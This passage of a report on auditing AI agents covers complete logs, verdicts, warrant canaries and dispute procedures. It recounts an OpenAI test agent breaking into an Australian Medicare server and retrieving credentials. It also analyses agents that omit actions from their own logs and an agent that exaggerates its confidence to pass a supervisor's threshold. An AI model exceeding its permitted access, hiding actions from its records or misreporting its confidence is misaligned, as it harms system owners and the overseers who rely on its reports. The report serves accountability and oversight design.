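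Isolating one agent also doesn't stop the company from starting a second one outside the Airlock. Similarly, Popov says in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?* that an agent shouldn't be able to reset the spending cap on an advertising budget by passing the work to another agent.

Promises about a company's largest decisions are harder to enforce with a gate. If an AI company promises not to release a model without certain safeguards, its staff can normally still publish the model without going through software that anyone else controls. A gate could enforce such a promise only if an independent party controlled something essential to the release, such as a key needed to decrypt the model's weights, and the company had kept no other copy.

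## Whether records can show that something was not done

Suppose that in January 2028 the purchasing company announces that its agent kept to the payment limit throughout 2027. A supplier could refute this with evidence of one unapproved payment above 5,000 euros, but confirming it requires accounting for every payment the agent made, including any that nobody recorded.

If *P* is the set of all payments the agent made and *R* is the set of payments on record, the company's claim is

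for every *p* in *P*: not breach(*p*).

A checker can examine only the recorded payments. As long as the entries are genuine, each recorded payment was actually made, so a record of one that broke the limit refutes the claim that none did. Finding no such record confirms the claim only if the records include every payment that could have broken the limit.

People who rely on pledges expect staff, customers or reporters to expose a breach eventually, and they take years without a scandal as reassurance rather than trying to prove that nothing happened. Supporters of tamper-evident records want auditors to read a full history that nobody can alter undetected. Supporters of attestation infer what a machine didn't do from the code it was running. Supporters of gates want to make the forbidden act impossible, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards. Records, attestation and gates all miss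 a payment made through a route they don't cover, so much of the disagreement is about which routes exist and who watches them.

### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues offer the clearest method for testing such claims. They define a claim as auditable only if it specifies in advance the policy, the scope, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it is not auditable. An auditable claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts.

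| Verdict | When an auditor may give it |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy |
| Supported | Evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each one complied |
| Undecidable | Neither of the above, in which case the auditor names the missing record |

They illustrate the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. Under the firm's policy, every email sent outside the firm with an attachment must fall within a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand. The firm claims that all such emails in March 2026 met the policy. An auditor can use the agent's own log, the log of the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway's delivery log. The case has five states, each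 with different evidence.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on one email, and a person approved its grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the rest of March is still open |
| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, and the server's complete log has no grant | The March claim is contradicted |
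| D | The agent's log names no grant for another email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the settings show what the agent could do, not what it did. They would be much better evidence if they gave the agent no email tool and someone could confirm that they stayed in force all month. This is essentially the argument for attestation and gates.

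In state C, one email is enough to disprove compliance for the whole month, but only because the server's log is complete. The email is a violation only if it lacked approval, so the auditor has to prove that no approval was given. A breach of a flat ban on emailing anyone outside the firm would be easier to prove, since the delivery record would be enough. The payment limit has the same complication because it allows larger payments with approval.

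The fourth email in state E has several possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. A separate account for the agent would have ruled out the last explanation.

### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

The proof by Zhao and colleagues uses two possible histories. In the first, every email the agent sent had a grant. In the second, the agent sent the same emails plus one without a grant, which it left out of its log. An auditor who reads only the log sees the same records in both cases and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so an auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

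They use this argument to derive three conditions for support.

1. Something must rule out an unrecorded violation. The usual way is an independent record, one that the audited party neither writes nor can change. Without it, the extra email can always exist.
2. The approval must cover the action's arguments, meaning the details that determine its effect, and someone independent must have recorded it. Suppose an approval server records only that a manager approved "a payment" at 14:05. That entry fits a history in which she approved 800 euros and the agent paid 8,000. If the agent records the approval itself, the same entry fits a history in which she approved nothing.
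3. The auditor must establish completeness separately from integrity. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but an omitted action has no entry, so leaving it out changes no hash. Publishing the log's root elsewhere doesn't help either, because the root covers only what the company submitted.

Financial auditors distinguish "occurrence", which means that the recorded events happened, from "completeness", which means that every event was recorded. *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint cited by Zhao and colleagues, planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The insurance scheme's detection rate has a similar limit because it counts only recorded violations.

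The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them, which is reasonable because companies rarely fabricate evidence against themselves. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them and that the audited party can't alter their records. This second assumption is less safe. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway, so a customer would still have to trust the firm. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, since an action may bypass the gateway as well. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a real agent.

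A more practical objection is that "undecidable" covers everything from near certainty to complete ignorance, and a supplier often has to decide anyway. Let *b* be the supplier's initial estimate of the chance that the company broke the limit, and *d* the chance that a breach would have come to light by now. If nothing has come to light, the estimate becomes

*b* × (1 − *d*) / (*b* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *b*).

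Suppose the initial estimate is a 20 percent chance that a pledge was broken during the year. If people would have noticed a breach 90 percent of the time, a year without bad news lowers that estimate to about 2 percent. If they would have noticed only 10 percent of the time, it falls only to about 18 percent. A clean history can therefore be good evidence that a pledge was kept only if people would probably have noticed a breach.

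### The bank's payment log as the independent record

To make its claim auditable, the purchasing company could state that the named person had already approved the payee and amount of every payment above 5,000 euros that the agent ordered from account 4417 in 2027. The bank's payment log then serves as the independent record of payments. Someone outside the company needs to record the approvals too, because a company that keeps its own approval log could add a missing approval afterwards. The simplest solution is for the named person to approve payments in the bank's system.

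| What the bank's records show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A payment of 8,000 euros on 3 March, with no approval in a complete approval log | Contradicted |
| Fourteen payments above 5,000 euros, each with a matching earlier approval | Supported for this account |
| The same fourteen payments, but the bank has lost the approvals for a week that includes two of them | Undecidable |
| Thirteen approved payments, and an unapproved one from a login that the agent shares with staff | Undecidable, since an employee may have made it |

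The auditor should check every payment above the limit. Auditors often examine a sample, which is a sensible way to estimate an error rate but a poor way to confirm that something never happened. If one payment in 1,000 broke the limit and the auditor checks 100 at random, the auditor will miss it 90 percent of the time. The bank can avoid this by listing all payments above 5,000 euros, which should be few.

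Even the favourable verdict covers only account 4417, and the company may have others. EU countries keep central registers of bank accounts, but these are for authorities, not suppliers. A supplier could ask the company to list all its accounts in the contract, but would again have only the company's word that the list was complete.

The promise never to deceive a supplier is hard to check even with good records. Each supplier keeps the emails it receives, so the suppliers hold an independent copy of nearly everything the agent wrote to them. But the emails don't settle what counts as deception, and an agent can also deceive by staying silent, which leaves no email.

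### What a missing entry proves

In his protocol for signed receipts, Dembowski treats a missing "denied" receipt as proof that nobody consulted the policy. But an agent that never tries to overpay would have no "denied" receipt even if every payment was checked against the policy. The inference fails even when a breach is known to have occurred.

Suppose the bank's log shows the 8,000-euro payment of 3 March and the company's receipts include no denial that day. Perhaps nothing checked the payment against the policy. The gate may have checked it and allowed it, because someone had set the limit to 10,000 euros or the named person had approved the payment. Or the gate may have blocked the agent's first attempt, and then someone with the signing key rebuilt the chain of receipts without the denial and the agent paid by another route. The missing receipt is consistent with all these explanations,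 so it can't prove any one of them.

The records can support a weaker claim, that a particular payment bypassed the gate. The protocol requires a receipt for every action, whether the gate allows it or not. If an auditor knows that the receipts are complete and has ruled out a crash between the payment and its receipt, then a payment that appears in the bank's log without a receipt didn't go through the gate in the normal way. The auditor needs the bank's log to know that the payment happened and should have a receipt.

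Consecutive invoice numbers have the same limitation. If invoices 411 and 413 are in the file but 412 is not, a bookkeeper knows that one is missing. A sale that nobody invoiced never received a number, so it leaves no gap.

### Matching refusals to attempts

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, tries to make such gaps visible by recording every request as well as every refusal. The motivating case is xAI's model Grok. According to Kamimura, Grok generated millions of harmful images around January 2026 while xAI claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check whether the model had refused any requests.

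Under this proposal, the AI system logs an "attempt" with a hash of the user's prompt before it begins any safety check. It later logs one outcome for that attempt: a denial, a generated result or an error. An auditor checks that

attempts = denials + generated results + errors.

A log could contain equal numbers of attempts and outcomes even if one attempt had no outcome and another had two. Each outcome must therefore name exactly one attempt, and no two outcomes may name the same one. Logging each attempt before the safety check is a good rule because it stops an operator from logging only the requests that turn out to be harmless.

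If a record shows an attempt but no outcome, an entry may be missing or the request may still be waiting for human review. The draft recommends that operators document how long outcomes normally take but sets no limit. An auditor would need a fixed deadline, because otherwise an operator could leave awkward requests "pending" indefinitely.

The larger problem is requests that never enter the log. An image service might receive 1,000 requests but log only 960 attempts, with 30 denials, 925 generated images and 5 errors. The outcomes add up to 960, so the log would pass the check even if the service produced a forbidden image for each of the 40 unlogged requests. Kamimura acknowledges that the method can't detect a system that bypasses logging. The transparency service that stores the entries doesn't guarantee that the log is complete either, and the draft relies on auditors even to match attempts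 with outcomes.

The draft suggests trusted execution environments and attestation as ways to prevent omissions, but leaves the details to others. An attested program could log each request before passing it to the model. This would cover every request that goes through that program, but the operator could run a second, unlogged copy of the model behind an ordinary website.

Users could catch some omissions from the log, because they know what they asked for and could demand a receipt. But someone who has just obtained a forbidden image has no reason to demand one, unlike a customer who wants to challenge a refusal. The person shown in the image could hash it and search the log for a match, but the draft makes the hash of the result optional, and resaving an image usually changes its hash.

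Payments are easier to check because the bank can record each order it receives and whether it paid, held or rejected that order. The company can't remove an attempt from the bank's record. The bank won't see attempts that the company's own gate blocked, but those moved no money.

### Warrant canaries

Internet companies have long used a simpler kind of negative statement. A warrant canary is a regularly published notice that a company has not received a secret government order for its users' data. US law can forbid a company to reveal such an order, so a company that receives one stops publishing the notice, and readers are supposed to infer that an order has arrived.

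Riseup, an email provider used mainly by activists, let its warrant canary lapse in late 2016. In February 2017 it confirmed that it had received two sealed warrants from the FBI, so the lapse had correctly signaled a secret order. But many users had feared something much worse than the warrants' actual targets, an extortion ring and a ransomware operation. Riseup explained that its canary had been worded too broadly to renew under the gag order.

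Other missing canaries were harder to interpret. Reddit included a canary in its transparency report for 2014 but not in the one for 2015. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said only that he had been advised not to comment either way. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phones, removed its canary in 2016 and called this a business decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and several partners ran a site called Canary Watch to track these notices but stopped after about a year, partly because the notices varied too much in wording and timing to monitor reliably.

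Some laws also restrict warrant canaries. Since 2015, Australia has made it an offence to disclose whether certain warrants for journalists' data exist, which includes stating that no such warrant exists.

The purchasing company could adopt the idea by signing a statement each month that its agent made no unapproved payment above 5,000 euros. A manager who knew of a breach would have to sign a false statement or miss a month, and either is riskier than staying silent when no statement is expected. To avoid the ambiguity in Reddit's case, the company should agree in advance on what a missed month means. For example, it might entitle suppliers to see the bank's log.

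These monthly statements would still rest on what the company knows. A manager who hasn't noticed a breach will sign in good faith.

### How OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems around the middle of June 2026. At the start of July, OpenAI could still have stated in good faith that it knew of no such case in June.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent then turned to a statistics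 portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, early on 19 June Australian time. There it found a way to run commands on the server, and it read internal files and created a test file.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records of its models' activity. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company searched "billions" of earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

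The agency, which controlled the server, apparently hadn't noticed the breach. According to Information Age, the agency's security team found OpenAI's email in a public inbox on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability four days later. The server log, the independent record that might have exposed the breach, played no known part in its discovery.

This fits the asymmetry in Zhao's proof. If OpenAI had declared that its test agents would never enter non-public systems, its transcripts could not have supported the claim, because OpenAI controlled them, but they would have contradicted it. OpenAI found this evidence only because it had kept the transcripts and a different incident gave it a reason to search them.

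OpenAI's assurances about what the agent did not do were less reliable. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The company apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's account of that statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. The two documents may use "credentials" differently, but a reader of the email would have concluded that none were involved. OpenAI still maintains that the model accessed no individual patient records.

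The list of affected services also grew, so OpenAI's early list was a minimum, like Symantec's first count of its faulty certificates. The statement named four services, and OpenAI later added a fire-history service in New South Wales, where a model had used crafted queries to infer hidden details of a database, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October it was extending its review back to November 2025.

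Outsiders had little to check these accounts against. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) noted on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Archived code from the portal suggested that the site itself directed visitors to an address that required no login, so some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything.

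At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. The search is evidence that there were none, and Anthropic's earlier disclosure of breaches of other organizations' systems makes its testimony more credible. But people outside the company cannot determine whether there were any, because Anthropic wrote the records, chose the search method and reported the result.

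Government server logs could provide the independent record, but they would not always identify the visitor. In one of the Australian incidents, OpenAI's agents fetched data through third-party browsing and download services. The server's log might show only the service's address, which leaves the same uncertainty as the shared account in the email case.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access for its agents in these research environments, and they now see stored copies of web pages instead. It also says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff. If the block has no gaps, it is better evidence than another search of old transcripts, because it removes the route the agent used to reach the server. OpenAI would still have to show outsiders that the block covers every environment where its agents run.

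Australia plans legislation, due in 2027, that would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that until then companies decide for themselves whether to disclose them. A reporting duty would have shortened the 29 days between discovery and disclosure. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, the law would also have to require companies to keep transcripts and search them promptly.

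## Who decides that a constraint was broken, and how to dispute it

Suppose the bank's records for 2027 are complete and show that 8,000 euros left account 4417 on 3 March. The company admits the payment but says that the order was urgent and that the named person had approved it by phone. More payment records won't settle whether this broke the limit, so somebody has to read the declaration, hear both sides and decide.

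People who design these schemes disagree about who should decide whether a constraint was broken. Some want the party that witnesses the facts to take no part in the verdict. Others think a record is of little use without a verdict, and that choosing what to record already involves judgment.

### Google's Claimant Model

The *Claimant Model*, which comes with Google's Trillian software for running transparency logs, defines the roles involved when one party acts on a claim that it can't check. A claimant makes the claim in signed data called a statement. A believer relies on the claim to do something that it would not do if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can act against the claimant.

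The model's main example is Certificate Transparency. The last two columns apply the same terms to the purchasing agent.

| Term | Website certificates | Payment limit | Promise not to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "I am authorized to certify this key for this domain" | No payment above 5,000 euros leaves account 4417 on the agent's order without prior approval | The agent never deceives a supplier |
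| Statement | The signed certificate | The signed declaration | The signed declaration |
| Claimant | Certificate authority | The company | The company |
| Believer | Web browser | The company's insurer | A supplier |
| Verifier | Owner of the domain | The bank, which holds the payments and approvals | Nobody alone, since the supplier has the emails and the company has the invoices |
| Arbiter | Maker of the browser | An arbitrator named in the insurance policy | An arbitrator named in the supply contract |

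The model requires that a claim can be proved false and that a reader can understand it from the statement alone. The payment limit passes if the declaration defines what counts as an approval. The promise about deception fails because a reader would also need a definition of deceiving.

Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* allows one party to hold several roles. In the 2015 Symantec case, Google was both the verifier, because it owned google.com, and the arbiter, because it made Chrome. This caused little trouble because Symantec admitted issuing the certificates. If Symantec had denied this, it would have had to argue its case to the company that accused it.

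The arbiter matters more when the believer acts before the claim is checked. Under the strategy Trillian calls "trust but verify", the believer acts at once and someone checks the claim later. For example, an insurer covers the company in January and reads the payment log in December. Under "verify before use", the believer waits for the check, so a false claim should cause no harm and the arbiter matters less.

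### A witness that takes no view

A witness is easier to trust if it doesn't also decide whether a constraint was broken. If the bank confirms only that 8,000 euros left the account at 14:10, the supplier's bank can contradict a false answer. If the bank also decided whether the payment was allowed, it would be judging its own customer, and outsiders would find it harder to tell an honest mistake from a favour.

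It is also easy to add more neutral witnesses. Witnesses who co-sign a log's root should all reach the same result, so any disagreement points to an error or a lie, whereas honest judges can disagree about whether a phone call counts as approval. A plain record of what happened also leaves room for an appeal, because a second judge can re-examine the same facts, which would be impossible if the log contained only the word "violation".

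One counterargument is that recording facts changes nothing unless someone acts on them. Fina's unauthorized certificates were in public logs for more than 18 months before anyone acted. The choice of what to record also affects the verdict. If the company logs only approvals given in the bank's system, it has in practice decided that phone approvals don't count before any judge hears the argument.

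*Write-once Append-only Receipt Digests (WARD)* (Cowles, 2026) proposes a witness that records events without seeing their content. When an agent acts, other software sends the witness an identifier for the event and a hash of its content. The witness adds the time and links the entry to the previous one in a hash chain. For the payment of 3 March, it would hold a reference number, a hash and a time, but no amount or payee. It can't leak the payment's details or judge them, and its log can go to any court or auditor without revealing much.

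A hash alone can't hide content with only a few possible values, such as "approved" or "denied", so Cowles advises adding random data before hashing, as in a cryptographic commitment.

A judge can use a WARD entry only if somebody still has the original event. The company would hand over the payment record, and the judge would hash it and compare the result with the entry. If the company has lost the record, the parties need a default rule, such as the insurance scheme's rule that a provider without records loses.

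WARD also leaves operators much choice over what is recorded, even with a witness that sees no content. They may witness only some events, and Cowles gives the example of recording only denied requests. If a purchasing company did this, its record would omit every payment its gate wrongly allowed. The draft recommends describing such a selection in a "scope" field, but that field lies outside the hash chain, so the company could reword it later without breaking any hash. A gap in coverage may also be innocent, because the witness must never delay the agent, and if it fails, the payment goes ahead without an entry.

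The draft is the work of one person at a London company, and it expires in March 2027 unless he renews it.

### A formal argument for separate roles

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, give a mathematical reason for separating some of these roles. They study an agent that states its confidence *r* before each task. A supervisor lets it act only if *r* reaches a threshold *t*. The agent's true chance of success is *p*, which the supervisor can't see. Training rewards the agent for accurate reports and also for tasks that the supervisor approves. In a simple version, its payoff is

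−*w*₁ × (*r* − *p*)², plus *w*₂ × *R* if *r* ≥ *t*.

Here *R* is the value of the task, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights on accuracy and on approval. If *p* is below *t*, an honest agent gets zero. An agent that exaggerates just enough to reach the threshold does better whenever

*w*₂ × *R* > *w*₁ × (*t* − *p*)².

If *p* is 0.7, *t* is 0.9, and *w*₁ and *R* are both 1, exaggerating loses 0.04. It therefore gives a net gain when the weight on approval exceeds 0.04.

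This leads to a trilemma. If the most useful action sometimes falls below the threshold, no agent can always choose that action, always report its confidence accurately and always act without a human. Under a fixed threshold, it can do any two of the three. Exaggerated confidence can be detected afterwards, but only over many tasks. By the paper's formula, about 600 observed tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with error rates of 5 percent.

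One of the paper's two remedies is role separation, in which a second component, the critic, reports confidence instead of the agent. The critic is rewarded in training only for accuracy, so exaggerating earns it no reward. The supervisor then blocks every task whose reported confidence is below the threshold, and nobody carries those tasks out.

The "separation" in this result is between acting and reporting inside the agent's own system. The same supervisor still sets the threshold and decides, so the result gives no reason to keep a witness apart from a judge. It does support the rule that whoever supplies facts to a judge should gain nothing from the verdict, which favours the bank's log over the company's. The proof also assumes that the critic knows the true chance of success as well as the agent does. A bank knows the size of a payment but not whether an email was honest.

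### Four kinds of judge

The parties can give the verdict to a rule, an arbitrator, a vote or an auditor.

| Judge | Suits | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that anyone can recompute | The payment limit | Complete records and exact wording | It can't consider a circumstance that nobody wrote down |
| An arbitrator | Unclear wording, deception | Agreement in advance on who it will be | Cost, delay, and the influence of whoever picks the candidates |
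| A vote of token holders | Public events with an obvious answer | Evidence that everyone can see | A few holders can control the result, and some have bet on it |
| A paid auditor | Regular checks of private records | Access to those records | The company being checked often chooses and pays |

If a rule can be recomputed, nobody has to trust the judge to apply it correctly. If the insurer doubts the result, it can run the program itself. But somebody has to supply the inputs, which *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) calls the oracle problem. The paper's example is a rule that takes effect once enough independent parties have adopted it. Whoever counts those parties controls the outcome, even though the rule is public.

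Kroehl's solution is to write the counting method into the rule. His protocol combines five conditions, including a minimum number of participants, a minimum number of separate groups and a cap on any one participant's share of the votes. Anyone can recompute all five from published data. This works when the data already contains the relevant facts, but a bank transfer happens elsewhere, so someone must report it. People checking the payment limit this way would no longer have to trust the judge, but they would still have to trust the bank. Kroehl's company sells this kind of infrastructure, and he acknowledges that one organization still runs its central registry.

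### Votes by token holders

Prediction markets provide the best evidence on judging by vote. On Polymarket, people bet on real events, and a service called UMA is used to settle the answer before anyone gets paid. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), one party proposes an answer and posts a bond. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. After a challenge, holders of UMA's token vote, which takes two to four days. Larger holdings carry more votes, and those who vote against the final result lose some of their tokens.

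A stake on the payment limit could work the same way. The deposit would return to the company in January 2028 unless someone posted a bond and alleged a breach.

Polymarket says that only 0.2 percent of its contracts reach a vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) studied one group of Polymarket's markets from September to November 2025 and found that the first proposed answer matched the final one more than 99.7 percent of the time. Because an unchallenged answer becomes final automatically, that figure mostly shows how seldom people objected rather than how accurate the answers were.

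The contested cases are more troubling. CoinDesk (2025) reported that a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April resolved to "yes", although the two sides had reached no official agreement. The market had $7 million at stake, and many users suspected that one large token holder had swung the vote. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes another 2025 market, on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. The vote came out as "no", although several news outlets had called his outfit at a NATO meeting a suit.

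Votes are concentrated enough to make such suspicions plausible. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass a result. Many voters also bet. A Wall Street Journal analysis published by Mint found that at least 60 percent of active voters over the past year had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost.

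The penalty for minority voters is meant to encourage truthful votes, on the theory that honest people will converge on the obvious answer. When the answer isn't obvious, the penalty encourages voters to guess what the largest token holders will do. Token holders debate disputes on a public chat server before they vote, so a large holder can easily make its view known.

Some of these disputes would have been hard for any judge, and they are useful warnings for anyone drafting a constraint.

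- The company Strategy sold bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 but reported the sale on 1 June. A market on whether it would sell by 31 May twice came out as "no", and Protos reported a further challenge. A declaration for 2027 should therefore state that the date of the payment counts, even if the bank finds it in January 2028.
- A market on cuts by the US Department of Government Efficiency relied on the figure shown on a tracking website. The website showed more than the required 3 billion dollars, but Protos called that figure false. A payment limit that relies on the company's own approval log invites the same conflict.
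- A market worth 345 million dollars stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the requirement of a "permanent" peace, as Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported.
- A 59-million-dollar market asked whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform in 2025. The company opened it to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed over whether it was "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

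Timing causes the most disputes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 54 percent of 3,323 UMA votes ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. A judge of the payment limit could make the same mistake by ruling, before December's payments were in, that the company had kept to the limit.

A token vote would suit the purchasing company poorly in any case. The company would have to publish its payments for anonymous voters to judge them, and its competing suppliers could then see what it pays each of them.

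### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can read private records without publishing them. But an auditor who wants next year's contract gains from approving the client and loses only if someone exposes a false report. The inequality for the exaggerating agent describes these incentives fairly well.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a field experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for a random group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The changes were tested together, so the experiment doesn't show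 how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

The White House Accord calls for external auditors but sets no standards for them. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further on access, proposing to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

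An embedded evaluator could examine transcripts and internal tests that outsiders never see, and might notice a problem before the company discloses it. But the evaluator depends on the company for access to the building, accounts and documents, and one who also needs its permission to publish acts more as an adviser than a judge. A relying party should ask who selects and pays the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish a finding over its objection.

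The purchasing company could copy the Gujarat arrangement on a small scale. Its insurer would pick the auditor from a list each year, and the company would pay the insurer a fixed fee regardless of what the auditor found.

### A dispute procedure for agents

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) sets out a full procedure for disputes over deals between agents. Stone assumes that both agents keep signed, hash-chained records, and starts from the premise that a valid record proves what an agent did, but not that the customer got what it asked for.

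1. Before any deal, each principal, meaning the person or company behind an agent, signs an arbitration mandate. It names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. A later change doesn't affect deals already under way.
2. An agent may flag a problem, but only a principal can file a dispute. The time limit is 72 hours for smaller deals and 14 days for larger ones. The filing fee is 10 percent of the deal's value, within fixed limits, and the filer gets it back only on winning.
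3. The payment stays in escrow while both sides submit evidence.
4. The system draws arbitrators at random from the pool. AI panels handle deals up to 1,000 dollars, and human arbitrators handle the rest.
5. The arbitrators order the escrow to pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money, within 4 hours for smaller deals and 24 hours for larger ones.
6. Either side can appeal once, for one and a half times the original fee. Four of five new arbitrators must agree, and their ruling is final.

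The procedure divides disputes into two classes. Code is supposed to settle "cryptographic" disputes, such as those over a broken hash chain, an expired permission or an agent that exceeded its authority. "Semantic" disputes must go to arbitrators. These concern poor quality, unclear instructions or work that follows the wording but misses the purpose. Each side may try to put its complaint in the class that favours it, so the software has to check the label against the evidence.

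Stone illustrates a semantic dispute with a hotel booking. A business asks its agent for a room in Portland, meaning the one in Oregon, but the agent spends 250 dollars on a room in Portland, Maine. The records are perfect, but they don't settle the dispute because the instruction didn't name a state. The panel returns 175 dollars to the business and gives the seller 75. The business also loses half of its 25-dollar filing fee.

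A ruling never changes the original record. The arbitrator signs a new entry containing the verdict and the hash of the record it overrides. Anyone who later checks the deal follows the most recent valid ruling, but the older entries remain, so a reader in 2028 could see what the agent's log showed, what the first panel decided and how the appeal changed that decision. This is the draft's best idea, and it would work for declared constraints too. It also separates recording from judging, since the arbitrator can overrule what the record appears to show but can't edit it.

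The published checking code confirms that a ruling is genuine and carries out its verdict, but it does not test whether an agent exceeded its authority. It also requires an arbitrator's signed ruling even in disputes that are meant to need none. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, one part of the draft refunds the buyer, while another recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. The second rule is better because under the first, a buyer could win by overloading the arbitrators.

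Stone's company, SwarmSync, also compiles the list of arbitrators, and the draft says that a single operator could dominate the list. The design came from a brainstorming session with a panel of nine agents. Stone wants a 90-day pilot before general use, and this version covers only business deals within the United States.

The time limits are the most serious problem for a declared constraint, because a party that doesn't object before the deadline is treated as having accepted. This is reasonable for a hotel room, which the buyer can inspect, but a broken constraint may not be discovered in time. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records, and a supplier may need much longer to learn that a quoted price was false.

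### A dispute over the payment limit

Suppose the company has staked 12,500 euros on keeping to its payment limit, and its insurer gets the money if the company breaches it. In January 2028 the insurer finds the 8,000-euro payment in the bank's list and claims the stake.

The defence that the order was urgent fails because the declaration has no exception for urgency. The phone call is harder to judge. If the declaration counts only approvals in the bank's system, the rule returns "breach" regardless of the call. If it requires only "a named person's approval", as the original promise did, no program can decide, so an arbitrator would have to question the named person, who works for the company, and look for other evidence such as phone records.

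Even the exact version can give the wrong answer. Suppose the bank's approval log does contain an entry for this payment, at 13:20, and the payment log shows the money leaving at 14:10. The program finds an earlier approval and returns "no breach". The insurer then notices that the approval log uses universal time and the payment log uses local time, which is one hour ahead in March. The approval came at 14:20 local time, ten minutes after the money left.

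The rule was sound and both logs were accurate, but the program compared times from two different clocks. The parties therefore need a way to appeal even when a program produces the first verdict. An arbitrator can sign a ruling that awards the stake to the insurer and refers to the earlier result. Anyone can then correct the program, rerun it on the same two logs and confirm the new result.

### A dispute over deception

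In May 2027 the purchasing agent tells a supplier that a competitor charges 40 euros per unit. The supplier cuts its price from 45 euros to 40 for an order of 500 units, giving up 2,500 euros. In November a former employee of the competitor mentions that the real price was 46 euros.

The supplier has the email but not the competitor's invoice. It files a dispute under the supply contract, and the arbitrator orders the company to produce the invoice and the text that the agent had in its context when it wrote the email. If an outside witness recorded hashes of both in May, without knowing what they contained, the arbitrator can confirm that nobody has altered them since.

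The invoice shows that the price was false, but whether the agent deceived the supplier depends on the standard in the contract. Under the standard Andon Labs used for its vending-machine tests, a false figure is a lie if the true one was in the model's context. If the context included the 46-euro invoice, the supplier wins. If the agent had seen only a 40-euro quote that the competitor later withdrew, it made an honest mistake, and the supplier would need a promise about accuracy to recover its money. If the company kept no record of the context, it should lose by default.

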